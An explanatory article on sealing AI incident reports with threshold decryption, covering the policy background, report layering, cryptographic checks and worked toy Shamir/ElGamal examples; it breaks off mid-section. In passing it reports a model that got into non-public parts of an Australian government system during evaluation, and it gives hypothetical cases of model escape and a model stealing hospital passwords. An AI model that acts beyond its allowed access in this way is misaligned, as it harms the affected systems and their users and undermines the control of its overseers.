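# Threshold decryption and break-glass disclosure of sealed AI incident data

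## What a sealed incident report is for

A sealed incident report is an encrypted account of a serious AI incident that only its author can read until a group of appointed states or institutions agrees to open it. The author, called the depositor, may be a government, an agency or an AI company. Each member of the group, called a holder, keeps one piece of the decryption key, and a fixed number of holders must act together to decrypt the report. Cryptographers call this threshold decryption. Break-glass access, a term borrowed from fire alarms, is emergency access that bypasses the normal permission and leaves evidence that someone used it.

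No system of this kind is known to be in operation for AI incidents. Joint decryption has a published mathematical basis and working software, and in the autumn of 2026 governments began agreeing on channels for telling each other about AI incidents. Nobody has publicly combined the two, so claims about how the combination would behave are inferred from what is known about each part.

### The disclosure problem

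In June 2026 a model that OpenAI was training and evaluating internally got into non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records of individual patients or clients, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). As far as anyone knows, the incident did little harm, but it raised two problems that many AI incidents will share. The company and the affected system were in different countries, and a full account of how the model got in would help both the Australians who had to fix the weakness and anyone who wanted to exploit it first.

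Other countries may want the details of an incident within hours, when the developer may still be working out what happened. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes a framework for deciding when to escalate. It picks out a few cases that other countries should hear about at once, before anyone has confirmed harm. These include AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft or escape of model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model), and a developer's loss of control over its system. The paper's reason for early notice is that the time to intervene is short and no single actor can see the whole path of the risk.

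Those details are dangerous to hand over. A description of what a model did is evidence of what it can do. A description of how thieves took the weights also reveals the developer's defences, and a transcript detailed enough for a laboratory to check a model's advice about a pathogen may be detailed enough for someone to follow that advice. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes the same problem in safety research generally, where a test that measures how well a model conducts cyberattacks can also help to train a model to conduct them. The commentary treats incident reporting as one of the safer subjects for talks with China because it can avoid technical secrets. That seems right for short, general reports, but it is much less reassuring for reports that would let another country's engineers stop an attack.

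### Four ways to respond

The depositor can say nothing. This is the easiest choice because the organisation that shares an incident bears the burden of sharing while everyone else benefits, as *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out. Organisations also under-report because they fear exposing intellectual property, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents. Silence between rival states carries a further risk. According to an EconoTimes summary of his argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche warned that the United States and China lack shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice, so one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

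Publishing an incident report reaches every possible victim, including those nobody thought to contact, but it also reaches every possible attacker. Aviation is the usual model for publishing safely. *Beyond Predictable Paths* describes European Union rules on aviation occurrences that combine mandatory and voluntary reporting, non-punitive treatment of those who report, and compulsory removal of identifying details. AI could borrow a good deal of this. But removing identifying details hides who had the accident, and in a serious AI incident the sensitive part is often how it happened, such as a method for getting past a model's safeguards that still works after the company's name is removed.

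A third option is to tell one trusted person or body. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* proposed a neutral third party that would collect private incident information from each organisation under a non-disclosure agreement and anonymise it. This may well be the best of the four options for companies under a single government, and it needs no unusual cryptography. Its weakness is that a single leak, break-in or court order exposes everything the body has collected. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adds that accountability becomes crucial once only a small group can see the full details. Rivals would also struggle to find a body they all trust. It is hard to picture Beijing giving the technical details of a Chinese failure to an office that Washington could subpoena, or the reverse.

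The last course is to deposit the details in encrypted form and let a group decide later whether to read them. Three things come with it:

- The record is fixed. Once others have copies of the encrypted file, the depositor cannot quietly rewrite its account as lawsuits or diplomatic pressure build up.
- No single holder can read the report, so a spy or a thief has to compromise several institutions instead of one.
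- In an emergency the holders can open the report without asking the depositor again. This matters if the company has gone bankrupt, or if the government concerned has stopped answering its hotline.

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) attributes the value of a flight recorder to two facts: someone other than the airline builds and seals it, and someone other than the airline controls when it can be inspected. The paper contrasts this with a logbook that the crew write themselves. A sealed incident report has only the second property. The organization reporting the incident still writes the report, as the crew write their logbook, and sealing it does not make the entries true.

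A sealed report can't help anyone until it is opened. If a depositor knows who is in danger, such as a state whose hospitals are under attack, it should warn them directly and quickly, and seal only what it can't safely send. Cryptography also can't keep the report secret after it is opened, because anyone who reads it can copy it, brief a minister or pass it to a weapons laboratory.

The sealed report therefore has a fairly narrow use. It suits details that are too dangerous to hand over now but that others might need later, at a time when they could not count on the depositor to provide them. Nobody has measured how many incidents meet these conditions.

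### Keys, shares and thresholds

The oldest kind of encryption uses the same key to lock and unlock a message, so the sender and receiver must both have it and keep it secret. Public-key encryption uses a linked pair of keys. Anyone may have the public key, which turns readable text into unreadable ciphertext, but only the matching private key can turn it back. Similarly, anyone can push an envelope through a letterbox, but only the person with the key can take it out. A depositor can therefore seal an incident report at any time, without sharing a secret with the holders or waiting for their permission.

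Normally one person or machine keeps the private key and can read everything that arrives. In a threshold system, each of n holders has only one piece of the key, called a key share. Under a "k of n" rule, any k holders can open a report together, but fewer than k cannot.

*Farewell to Westphalia* (2025), a work on blockchain-based government, describes the classic method, published by the cryptographer Adi Shamir in 1979, in which a community splits an encryption key into shares and gives them to different members. The simplest way to use the shares is to combine them and rebuild the key, but whoever owns the computer on which this happens then has the whole key and can read every other report encrypted with it. Threshold decryption avoids rebuilding the key. Each holder applies their share to the encrypted report on their own machine and sends out only the result, called a partial decryption.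 Enough partial decryptions together reveal the text of that one report, and the shares never leave the holders' machines.

Suppose five holders each have one share of the decryption key, and opening a report takes three shares. Bloc A appoints holders A1 and A2, rival bloc B appoints B1 and B2, and the fifth holder, N, is a neutral body. On Monday, a developer in bloc A loses control of a model, seals a report and sends the ciphertext to all five holders. On Thursday, B1 notices strange traffic in its hospital networks and asks to open the report. A1 and A2 refuse. If B2 and N agree, they and B1 can read the report anyway. If N declines, bloc B cannot read it because it has only two shares.

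N has a lot of influence here. Raising the threshold to four would remove its casting vote, but either bloc could then prevent any opening by doing nothing.

Key escrow is an arrangement in which third parties keep the means to decrypt someone else's data. Its record is discouraging, especially in the case of the Clipper chip, a US government scheme of the 1990s. A sealed incident report requires less access than Clipper did, because the depositor seals a single document of its choosing and the escrow doesn't cover the rest of its communications.

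### Notifications and sealed reports

Most government discussion of incident sharing is now about notification. NIST's May 2026 workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, define incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body or authority. They distinguish it from information sharing, the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. In both cases the recipient can read the message when it arrives.

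The recipient can't read a sealed report when it arrives, so the report needs an outer notice, a short unencrypted statement that gives, for instance, the date, category and severity. In the example above, the outer notice might give Monday's date, "loss of control" and a high severity grade. The sealed part would contain the logs, the route the model took and the weakness it used. Without the notice, B1 would have no way to connect its strange traffic on Thursday with a file that had arrived on Monday.

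### Incident sharing in late 2026

The most prominent arrangement is between the United States and China. After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and further work on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The passages from their statements reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the White House wrote of "SI incidents", for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese State Council of "AI incidents". Both governments also promised a dialogue on risks and benefits, with an exchange in November.

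The announcement left most working details open. In mid-November, EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what either side should do after an alert. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said one of the trip's main achievements was an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters account published by AsiaOne, does not mention the incident channel. By early December, there was no public report that the separate dialogue had met or that the channel was working, though either could have happened quietly. The two leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

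On 28 October, Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong suggested an international pilot for AI incident reporting, modelled on aviation and covering near misses as well as harm. Interested countries would first agree on common incident categories and what to share, then explore how to collect and exchange the information securely, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). How the information would be secured is still undecided.

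Nine governments and nine companies then signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* of 9 November (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Neither the United States nor China signed. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The signatories committed themselves to information sharing, reporting and early warning, but on a joint mechanism they only recognised the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

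The most detailed public designs come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (Elmgren and Koh), written after the May 2026 summit in Beijing, recommended a voluntary, bilateral channel, run by civilians and used only for communication. It would carry factual, technical information about sudden events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response, but not accusations of blame. Speed was one of the paper's main arguments, since the existing Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren) proposed a standing forum with four jobs: shared definitions, routine information sharing, notification procedures, and consultation and review after an incident. A sealed report would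 fit the last of these best, because a review months later needs an account written at the time and unchanged since.

All of these arrangements and proposals concern notification or ordinary information sharing, and none provides for jointly held keys. Such keys would add little to a strictly bilateral channel, because one holder on each side allows only two thresholds. If one holder is enough, the rival country can read the report on arrival. If both are needed, the depositor's own side can veto disclosure. A threshold is useful only when third parties also hold shares, which requires a wider agreement than Washington and Beijing have made. That agreement may be hard to reach. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that at the Shenzhen meeting Trump opposed global rules for AI, while Xi urged safety coordination between the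 two countries.

Searches of preprints and the web found no published proposal to put AI incident data under threshold decryption. Such a system would fill a known gap. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* noted in 2025 that no dedicated, secure infrastructure existed for comprehensive incident reports, and *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, still lists privacy-preserving incident sharing as an open project. It suggests using anonymisation, aggregation and access control.

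Similar ideas have appeared in work on other subjects. *Farewell to Westphalia* suggests keeping information secret until a community agrees to release it, but it is concerned with the secrets of a self-governing community. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) covers the identities behind AI agents in China, and compares state escrow with threshold-controlled keys. The paper's own design uses state escrow, though it acknowledges that the threshold model resists abuse better. It also expects state escrow to work only within a country's borders, because one country should not honour another's tracing requests without its own due process. Incident reports that have to pass between rival states would immediately face this limit.

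## What is sealed, and how others can check it

The depositor writes an account of the incident, divides it into an outer notice and one or more encrypted layers, signs and timestamps the package, and sends a copy to every holder. Existing reporting rules settle much of what the account should contain, and a scheme designed for nuclear declarations shows how to divide and sign it. It is harder to give the holders reason to trust the file, because they can't read it. Until they open it, they can't tell whether the account is true or complete, or whether the file contains text at all.

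### What a report contains

The EU's AI Act obliges providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A voluntary Code of Practice gives them one way to comply. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that Code, a company that has signed up reports nine things, to the best of its knowledge:

1. when the incident started and ended
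2. the harm, and who suffered it
3. the chain of events that led to it
4. the model involved
5. what material exists to show the model's involvement
6. what the company has done or intends to do
7. what it recommends that the authorities do
8. a root cause analysis, covering the model's outputs, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed or that someone got around
9. patterns from its monitoring that may be connected, such as near misses

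The first seven items go into an initial report, and the deadline depends on the harm. The company has two days if its model seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and five for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the theft or escape of model weights. It has ten days for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each deadline runs from when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report with all nine items within 60 days of resolving the incident. It keeps its records for at least five years.

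These deadlines are long for an emergency. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposed that American developers notify a government agency within 24 hours. The deadlines are also demanding for companies without a reporting procedure. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no information about serious-incident reporting frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. A depositor following the EU timetable would probably file a report with few details in the first week and add the root cause, often the most dangerous item, weeks later.

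The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, has a longer list with no deadlines. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) reduces 88 candidate criteria to 29, of which seven are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is submitting the report, supporting material, severity and type of harm. Anyone can submit a report, including a victim who knows nothing about the model's internals, so many of the answers come from fixed menus, such as a severity scale from "hazard" to "disaster". The date, the country, the name of the system and the steps to reproduce the incident are optional. If the incident involved a method of extracting weapons advice from a model, those steps would be instructions for doing it again.

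The two lists should be fairly easy to combine. In its draft guidelines, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), the European Commission aims to align incident monitoring under the AI Act with the OECD framework wherever possible. The OECD menus suit a short public notice, and the EU items suit the fuller account behind it.

### Dividing the report into layers

Neither list sorts its fields by how dangerous they are to share. The table gives one possible sorting, based on who would need each item and how soon.

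| Part of the deposit | Contents | EU items | OECD criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer notice, unencrypted | Date, broad category, severity, a contact | Start date | Title, severity, harm type, country |
| Response layer, sealed | Containment advice, indicators of compromise, affected systems | Affected group, model, actions taken, advice to authorities | System name and version, actions taken, infrastructure affected |
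| Technical layer, sealed separately | Model capabilities, exploit details, logs | Chain of events, evidence of the model's role, root cause, near misses | Description, supporting material, steps to reproduce, links to the model or its training data |

Indicators of compromise are traces that defenders can search for, such as network addresses or the fingerprints of malicious files. Neither list has a field for them, so a sealed report would need to add one. Indicators are less dangerous than the exploit, but an attacker who reads them learns which of its tools the defenders have recognised. Whether to seal the model's name is harder to decide, because publishing it helps other users of the model protect themselves but also shows attackers which model to target.

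Free text can reveal sensitive details in any layer. A careless title such as "model bypassed login by resending expired tokens" reveals the flaw, so the outer notice should probably use only menus.

The layers need separate keys, so that a group of holders who open the response layer do not also get the logs. They also need to be linked, so that the depositor cannot swap in a different technical layer later. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) describes a way to do this for North Korea's nuclear sites. An outer message gives a site's type, coordinates and status, along with a short fingerprint of an inner message that lists the warheads, missiles, uranium and plutonium stored there. North Korea can reveal the outer message and keep the inner one secret, but it can no longer change the inner one. An incident report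 could work the same way, with a fingerprint of the response layer in the outer notice and a fingerprint of the technical layer in the response layer.

The design has been published, but no state is known to have used it. It also provides no way to open a declaration without its author's cooperation, since North Korea would keep the text and decide when to reveal it.

### What the holders can check

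Suppose the developer in bloc A loses control of its model on Monday and submits a file of random characters instead of a report. The holders would see a serious-looking notice and some ciphertext, as they would with an honest report. Several cryptographic tools make this kind of cheating harder, and each proves something specific.

**A hash commitment proves that the text has not changed since the deposit.** A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, typically 256 or 512 bits. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives the general form, com = Commit(m; ρ), where m is the message and ρ is a random number. The commitment must be hiding (com reveals nothing about m) and binding (nobody can feasibly open the same com to two different messages). Short fields need ρ because their contents are otherwise easy to guess. For example, the OECD's severity menu has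 five named levels, so without ρ anyone could hash all five and see which one matched.

Because the holders already have the ciphertext, a commitment to the text is mainly useful for voluntary disclosure. Philippe and colleagues arrange the commitments in a tree, so that a state can reveal one entry and prove that it belonged to the original declaration without exposing the rest. A developer could likewise send its indicators of compromise to one hospital operator, which could check them against the deposit without involving the holders. If rival states don't trust the same hash function, each can propose one, and the combination is secure if either function is.

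**A signature proves who lodged the deposit, and a timestamp proves that it existed by a certain time.** A timestamping service signs the deposit's fingerprint together with the current time. The deposit could still be older than its timestamp, so Philippe and colleagues include a random number supplied by an outside party, which shows that the depositor made the commitment after that number existed. If each signature also covers the previous deposit, the deposits form a chain, and the depositor cannot later disown or drop one of them. That would suit the EU's four-weekly updates. But if a company discovered an incident in March and lodged its report in June, the report would get a valid June timestamp that did not reveal the delay.

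**Verifiable encryption proves that the holders' key will decrypt the ciphertext to a text with a stated property.** Without it, a depositor could encrypt a report under the wrong key, and nobody would know until someone tried to open it in an emergency. The Clipper chip had a similar weakness, since users could forge the field that was supposed to give investigators access. Under the definition in Takahashi and Zaverucha's *Verifiable Encryption from MPC-in-the-Head*, if the checker accepts the proof, the key's owner will obtain a text with the stated property, even if the person who encrypted it was malicious.

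The sender of a large file normally encrypts it with a short key for AES, the standard cipher for bulk data, and then encrypts that key with the recipient's public key. Takahashi and Zaverucha's software proves that this second step was done properly when the key is encrypted with Kyber, a public-key method designed to resist quantum computers. The proof was 22 kilobytes and took 68 milliseconds to make and another 68 to check. They tested it with one recipient's key, not with key shares held by several states, but they designed the method to work with many encryption schemes and mention threshold decryption as a goal.

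Their proof shows only that the recipient will recover the AES key that turns one known block of data into another. It does not show that the depositor used the same key for the report, or that the report contains words. Extending the proof to every block would show that the key is the same, but the computation required would grow with the size of the logs, and a properly encrypted file of random characters would still pass.

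Verifiable encryption can also bind the ciphertext to a public label that gives the conditions for decryption, such as an expiry date, as Camenisch and Shoup (2003) describe in *Practical Verifiable Encryption and Decryption of Discrete Logarithms*. Anyone who tries to decrypt under a different label learns nothing. If the outer notice were the label, nobody could move it to another report. However, the label cannot force the holders to respect its conditions, because enough of them together could decrypt under the correct label at any time.

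**A zero-knowledge proof shows that a hidden field meets a condition, without revealing the field.** This rules out random characters, at least in the structured parts of a report. In *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, Gopalakrishna (2026) built a system that lets one software agent prove to another that, for instance, a client's order is below a limit. A proof about a 32-bit number took 6.2 milliseconds to make and 1.0 to check on one ordinary cloud processor. A depositor could prove that the sealed severity is at least "serious incident", or that it lodged the report within five days of when it says it discovered the breach.

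The holders should choose these conditions themselves. In Gopalakrishna's system, a governance team signs each one, because a compromised agent could otherwise register a limit so loose that any value would pass. Even a well-chosen condition applies only to the value the depositor committed to, so if the depositor typed the wrong discovery date, the proof will be valid but about the wrong date.

**Signed machine logs prove what a particular system recorded at the time.** They come closest to evidence about the incident itself. The simplest version is a hash chain, in which each log entry includes a fingerprint of the one before. Changing an old entry therefore breaks all the later ones. A developer that runs its own log could still delete an entry and rebuild the chain, unless it had been regularly sending the latest fingerprint to outsiders.

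A stronger version takes the log out of the developer's control. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes CORDE, a system for AI services that handle private data. Before such a service discloses anything derived from a user's data, it must declare the disclosure to a ledger and wait for confirmation. The ledger runs in a separate trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. An AI developer might require a model's actions to be recorded in the same way before they happen. CORDE was not built for this, and if a model escaped to a computer without the ledger, its actions there would not be recorded.

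In the Code's recitals, signatories recognise that evidence has to be captured early, because information about an incident is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time they notice the incident. A sealed report written from memory two weeks later would be properly signed but contain little useful information.

A developer who lies carefully can pass all of these checks. Suppose a developer's model stole passwords from a hospital. The developer could deposit genuine, signed logs from the test server where the run began, omit the logs from the hospital, give the correct date and severity, and blame a contractor. An investigator would need other evidence to find the lie, and could probably find it only after the report had been opened.

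### Why a depositor might seal very little

If holders can open a report easily, the depositor has a reason to leave out whatever it least wants them to read, and the report may then contain little of value.

A simple calculation shows when this argument applies. Suppose a developer must deposit either a full account or a thin one that reveals nothing useful. Let p be the chance of an authorised opening and L the developer's loss if others read the full account. If holders open a thin account, investigators notice the omission with probability q, and the developer then faces a penalty F. The expected loss is pL for a full account and pqF for a thin one, so the full account is the better choice when L < qF. Because p cancels out, the choice depends only on L, the size of the penalty, and how likely investigators are to notice an omission.

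The argument applies again if the developer can stay silent. A full deposit still carries an expected loss of pL, while a silent developer loses only if someone discovers the incident by other means. Easier openings therefore make silence more attractive. Covert openings also make full accounts less attractive, because holders who secretly read a report learn its secrets but can't punish a false one without admitting what they did. If c is the chance of a covert opening, the condition becomes (p + c)L < pqF. With L = 10 and q = 0.5, the penalty F must exceed 20 if covert openings never happen, and 40 if they are as likely as authorised ones.

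Penalties are the most direct reply. Philippe and colleagues rely on the risk of exposure. If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it could send North Korea the coordinates and ask for proof that the site was in the sealed declaration. A missing site would lead to a special inspection, so North Korea would do better to declare everything from the start. Similarly, a state that traced an AI incident to a developer's network could ask the developer to reveal the relevant entry or admit that there was none.

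It would probably work less well, though. Missile silos stay in place, and satellites can photograph them. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute, proposes that states use this to demonstrate limits on their missiles without a treaty. They would make cryptographically protected declarations, and satellites would check randomly chosen silos. Nothing comparable watches the inside of an AI company, so q may be low. Collecting the penalty could also be a problem, because a government can fine a company under its jurisdiction, but rival states have no obvious way to fine each other.

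Reciprocal deposits are a possible substitute between states. Camenisch and Shoup describe a fair exchange in which two parties each encrypt their data under a trusted third party's key and prove they have done so before either reveals anything. If one backs out, the other can get the missing data from the third party. Two governments could exchange incident reports this way, with the holders as the third party. The exchange works well in Camenisch and Shoup's example because the data are digital signatures, which a computer can check for validity. A computer can't check whether two incident reports are equally candid, so a government could still trade a report with little detail for a full one. Reciprocity may also appeal only to countries that have incidents to report.

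Legal protection lowers L instead of raising F. The Code's signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says it remains to be seen whether this principle will hold in practice, though it notes that data-breach reports under EU privacy law don't automatically lead to sanctions. The AI Act's confidentiality rules also cover what signatories send to the AI Office. Neither protection extends beyond the EU, so if a holder in another bloc opened the report, that bloc's courts and prosecutors would follow their own rules.

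Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied incident reporting in nine American industries and found that few systems succeed at both learning from accidents and holding companies responsible. People do not volunteer reports to an agency that may fine them for the contents. A sealed system would have to punish false reports severely but treat honest reports of bad incidents leniently, and depositors would have to trust it to do so.

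There is some evidence that sealing can encourage reporting. Project Callisto lets students at 13 universities file a sexual assault allegation that stays confidential until someone else accuses the same person. According to Callisto's figures, relayed in *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018), survivors who visited its website were five times as likely to report an assault, and the average delay before reporting fell from 11 months to 4. People who visit such a website may already be more inclined to report, so the true effect could be much smaller. Callisto is also only loosely comparable to AI incident reporting, because a second victim gives the first a reason to come forward, and an AI company has no equivalent.

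### What the outer notice gives away

Rivals can learn something even from a notice limited to date, category and severity. The chairs who led drafting of the EU chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under it. With so few possible depositors, removing the company's name would hide little. A "loss of control" notice two weeks after a well-known model's release would point to its developer, and might encourage attackers to test that model for weaknesses.

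The timing and size of deposits also reveal information. Under the EU timetable, updates every four weeks would show that an incident was still unresolved, and a larger final file would suggest that the company had finished its root cause analysis. File size alone might distinguish a short note from a large collection of logs.

Dummy deposits can hide much of this. The several independent organisations that run the allegation escrow designed by Arun and colleagues file fake allegations at random times. Outsiders can't tell these fakes from real allegations, so a new file reveals little. Philippe and colleagues hide the number of nuclear sites in a similar way. They divide the map of North Korea into 151,200 points and make a commitment for each one, although they expect only 100 to 200 to contain a site. The other commitments are empty but look the same from outside.

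The equivalent for AI companies would be a fixed schedule on which every developer deposits a file of the same size at the same time, whether or not an incident has occurred. Deposits would have to be daily to meet the EU's two-day deadline with any margin, so 15 developers would deposit about 5,500 files a year, nearly all of them blank. If the files included logs, every blank file would have to be as large as the biggest expected log. The developer could instead keep the logs itself and deposit only their fingerprints. This would make any change to the logs detectable, but it wouldn't stop the developer from destroying them.

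A fixed schedule also makes a signed and dated blank deposit a statement that nothing reportable happened that day. If an incident from that day later comes to light, the developer can still claim not to have known about it, but can't claim that it hadn't got round to reporting the incident.

Dummy files are hard to combine with a useful outer notice. If the dummies carried no notice, every notice would mark a real incident, and if they carried invented ones, hospitals would waste time on false alarms. A workable system might therefore use the fixed schedule for near misses and contained incidents, and publish a notice when people outside the company may need to act, even though rivals will read it too.

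## How k of n holders decrypt a report together

Joint decryption builds on Shamir's 1979 method of splitting a secret into shares. In 1989, Yvo Desmedt and Yair Frankel used such shares with ElGamal encryption, a public-key method, so that a group could decrypt a message without ever putting its key back together. Systems such as Shutter Network use the technique today, letting a committee jointly decrypt transactions on the Ethereum blockchain one round after users submit them in encrypted form (Barbaraci, Schmid and colleagues, *Thetacrypt*, 2025).

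### Splitting a secret

Two points fix a straight line, and three points fix a parabola. With one point too few, the curve could still cross the vertical axis at any height. Shamir's method hides the secret at that crossing. To split a secret s so that k shares recover it, someone picks random numbers a₁, a₂ and so on, and forms a polynomial of degree k−1:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹

Holder number 1 gets f(1), holder 2 gets f(2), and so on. The secret is f(0), which nobody gets.

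The five holders from the earlier example have the numbers B1 = 1, B2 = 2, A1 = 3, N = 4 and A2 = 5. The threshold is three, so the polynomial has degree two. In this example, the secret is 7 and the polynomial is f(x) = 7 + 3x + 3x², with all arithmetic modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The five shares are then 2, 3, 10, 1 and 9.

Any three holders can recover the 7 by multiplying each share by a weight and adding the results modulo 11. These Lagrange weights depend only on which holders take part. Holder i's weight is the product of j/(j−i) over the other participants j. If B1, B2 and N take part, B1's weight is (2 × 4)/((2−1)(4−1)), or 8/3. Dividing by 3 modulo 11 is the same as multiplying by 4, because 3 × 4 = 12 leaves remainder 1, so the weight is 8 × 4 = 32, which is 10 modulo 11. The other two weights are 9 and 4. The sum is 10×2 + 9×3 + 4×1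 = 51, which is 7 modulo 11.

Suppose that only B1 and B2 pool their shares. They know that f(1) = 2 and f(2) = 3. The polynomial 8x + 5x² fits both points if the secret is 0, and 5 + 6x + 2x² fits if it is 5. Exactly one polynomial fits for each of the eleven possible secrets, and all eleven are equally likely, so B1 and B2 know no more about the secret than someone with no shares, however much computing power they have.

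This guarantee covers only the shares. In a public-key system, everyone also sees a public key computed from the secret, so the secret is safe only as long as nobody can reverse that computation.

### Opening one report and leaving the others sealed

Threshold ElGamal lets the holders use their shares without rebuilding the private key.

The calculations below are modulo 23, with 2 as the base. The powers of 2 repeat every eleven steps because 2¹¹ leaves remainder 1, so the shares above were modulo 11. The private key is 7, and the public key is 13, the remainder when 2⁷ = 128 is divided by 23.

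A depositor wants to seal the message 9. It picks a random number, 4, and computes 2⁴ = 16. It also raises the public key, 13, to the same power to get a mask, 13⁴ = 18 (mod 23). It then multiplies the message by the mask, which gives 9 × 18 = 162 = 1 (mod 23). The ciphertext is the pair (16, 1). Anyone who could work out the mask could divide it out and recover the message.

To open the report, each participating holder computes a partial decryption by raising the first number, 16, to the power of its share. Whoever combines the partial decryptions raises each one to the Lagrange weight of the holder who sent it.

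| Holder | Share (kept secret) | Partial decryption | Weight | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 2 | 16² = 3 | 10 | 3¹⁰ = 8 |
| B2 | 3 | 16³ = 2 | 9 | 2⁹ = 6 |
| N | 1 | 16¹ = 16 | 4 | 16⁴ = 9 |

The holders multiply the numbers in the last column to get the mask, 8 × 6 × 9 = 432, which is 18 modulo 23. They then divide the second half of the ciphertext by the mask to recover the message. The result is 1/18, which is 9 modulo 23 because 18 × 9 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 23.

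It works because multiplying powers adds their exponents. The product is 16 raised to 10×2 + 9×3 + 4×1, the same sum that gave 7 before. So the holders have computed 16⁷, which equals 13⁴, without anyone having to compute the 7 on its own.

Real systems use far larger numbers, typically with 77 digits or more. In this toy version, anyone could find the private key by trying eleven exponents, and N's partial decryption reveals its share, since 16 is 16¹. Working back from a power to its exponent is called the discrete logarithm problem, and the scheme depends on that problem being too hard to solve at real sizes.

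Suppose the same depositor seals a second report, with message 4 and random number 6. Its ciphertext is (18, 1). If someone kept the mask from the first opening and used it on this ciphertext, they would get 9 again, which is wrong because the second report has a different mask, 13⁶ = 6. To read the second report, three holders must each produce a new partial decryption. If the holders had rebuilt the private key to open the first report, anyone with a copy of that key could have computed 18⁷ = 6 and read the second report, as well as every other report sealed under the same key.

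If B1 and B2 send their partial decryptions to N before N sends its own, N can combine the three, read the report and send nothing back. The holders could avoid this by encrypting their partial decryptions to an agreed recipient, but then the recipient reads the report before anyone else, and the holders have to trust it to pass the report on.

ElGamal encrypts one number at a time, so for a folder of logs the depositor would use the two-step method from the previous section and encrypt only the short key with ElGamal. Barbaraci and colleagues encrypt the file itself with ChaCha20-Poly1305, a cipher that also detects tampering. Because the holders decrypt only the key, they do the same work for a one-page report as for a year of server logs.

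### Creating the key without a dealer

In the example, someone had to choose the 7. A dealer who chooses the key and hands out the shares could keep a copy of the key, which would defeat the purpose of splitting it among rival states. Distributed key generation removes the dealer. *Balancing Privacy and Compliance in DeFi* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a version by the cryptographer Torben Pedersen in a design for financial regulators. Users encrypt details of cryptocurrency transfers, and any three of five regulators can decrypt them. This is one of the published designs most similar to a sealed incident report.

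Each holder picks a random polynomial and publishes a commitment to it, so that it can't change the polynomial later. It then privately sends every other holder one point on the polynomial. Each recipient checks its points against the commitments and adds them up. The total is its share of a combined polynomial that nobody has ever seen in full.

In the toy example, suppose the five holders choose the constants 4, 9, 1, 10 and 5. These add up to 29, or 7 modulo 11, but each holder knows only its own constant. Each holder publishes 2 raised to its constant, which gives 16, 6, 2, 12 and 9. Multiplying these public numbers gives 13, the same public key as before. The group now has a key pair, and the private key exists only as five shares.

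Li and colleagues assume that fewer than the threshold number of regulators misbehave while generating the key. With five holders and a threshold of three, up to two can misbehave. B1 could still complain that A1 sent it a bad point, and A1 could deny it. Shoup (2025) published a simple way to encrypt the points so that others can check them, which should make it easier to tell who is lying. He expects its performance to be acceptable for groups of up to about 13 that only need to do this occasionally. An international body would probably be about that size. The same method can also renew the shares when the holders change.

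### Catching a wrong answer

A holder that wants to block decryption without openly refusing could send a false partial decryption. If B2 sends 4 instead of 2, the calculation yields 13 instead of 9. With a real report, the tamper-detecting cipher would reject the resulting key, so the holders would know that something was wrong but not who caused it.

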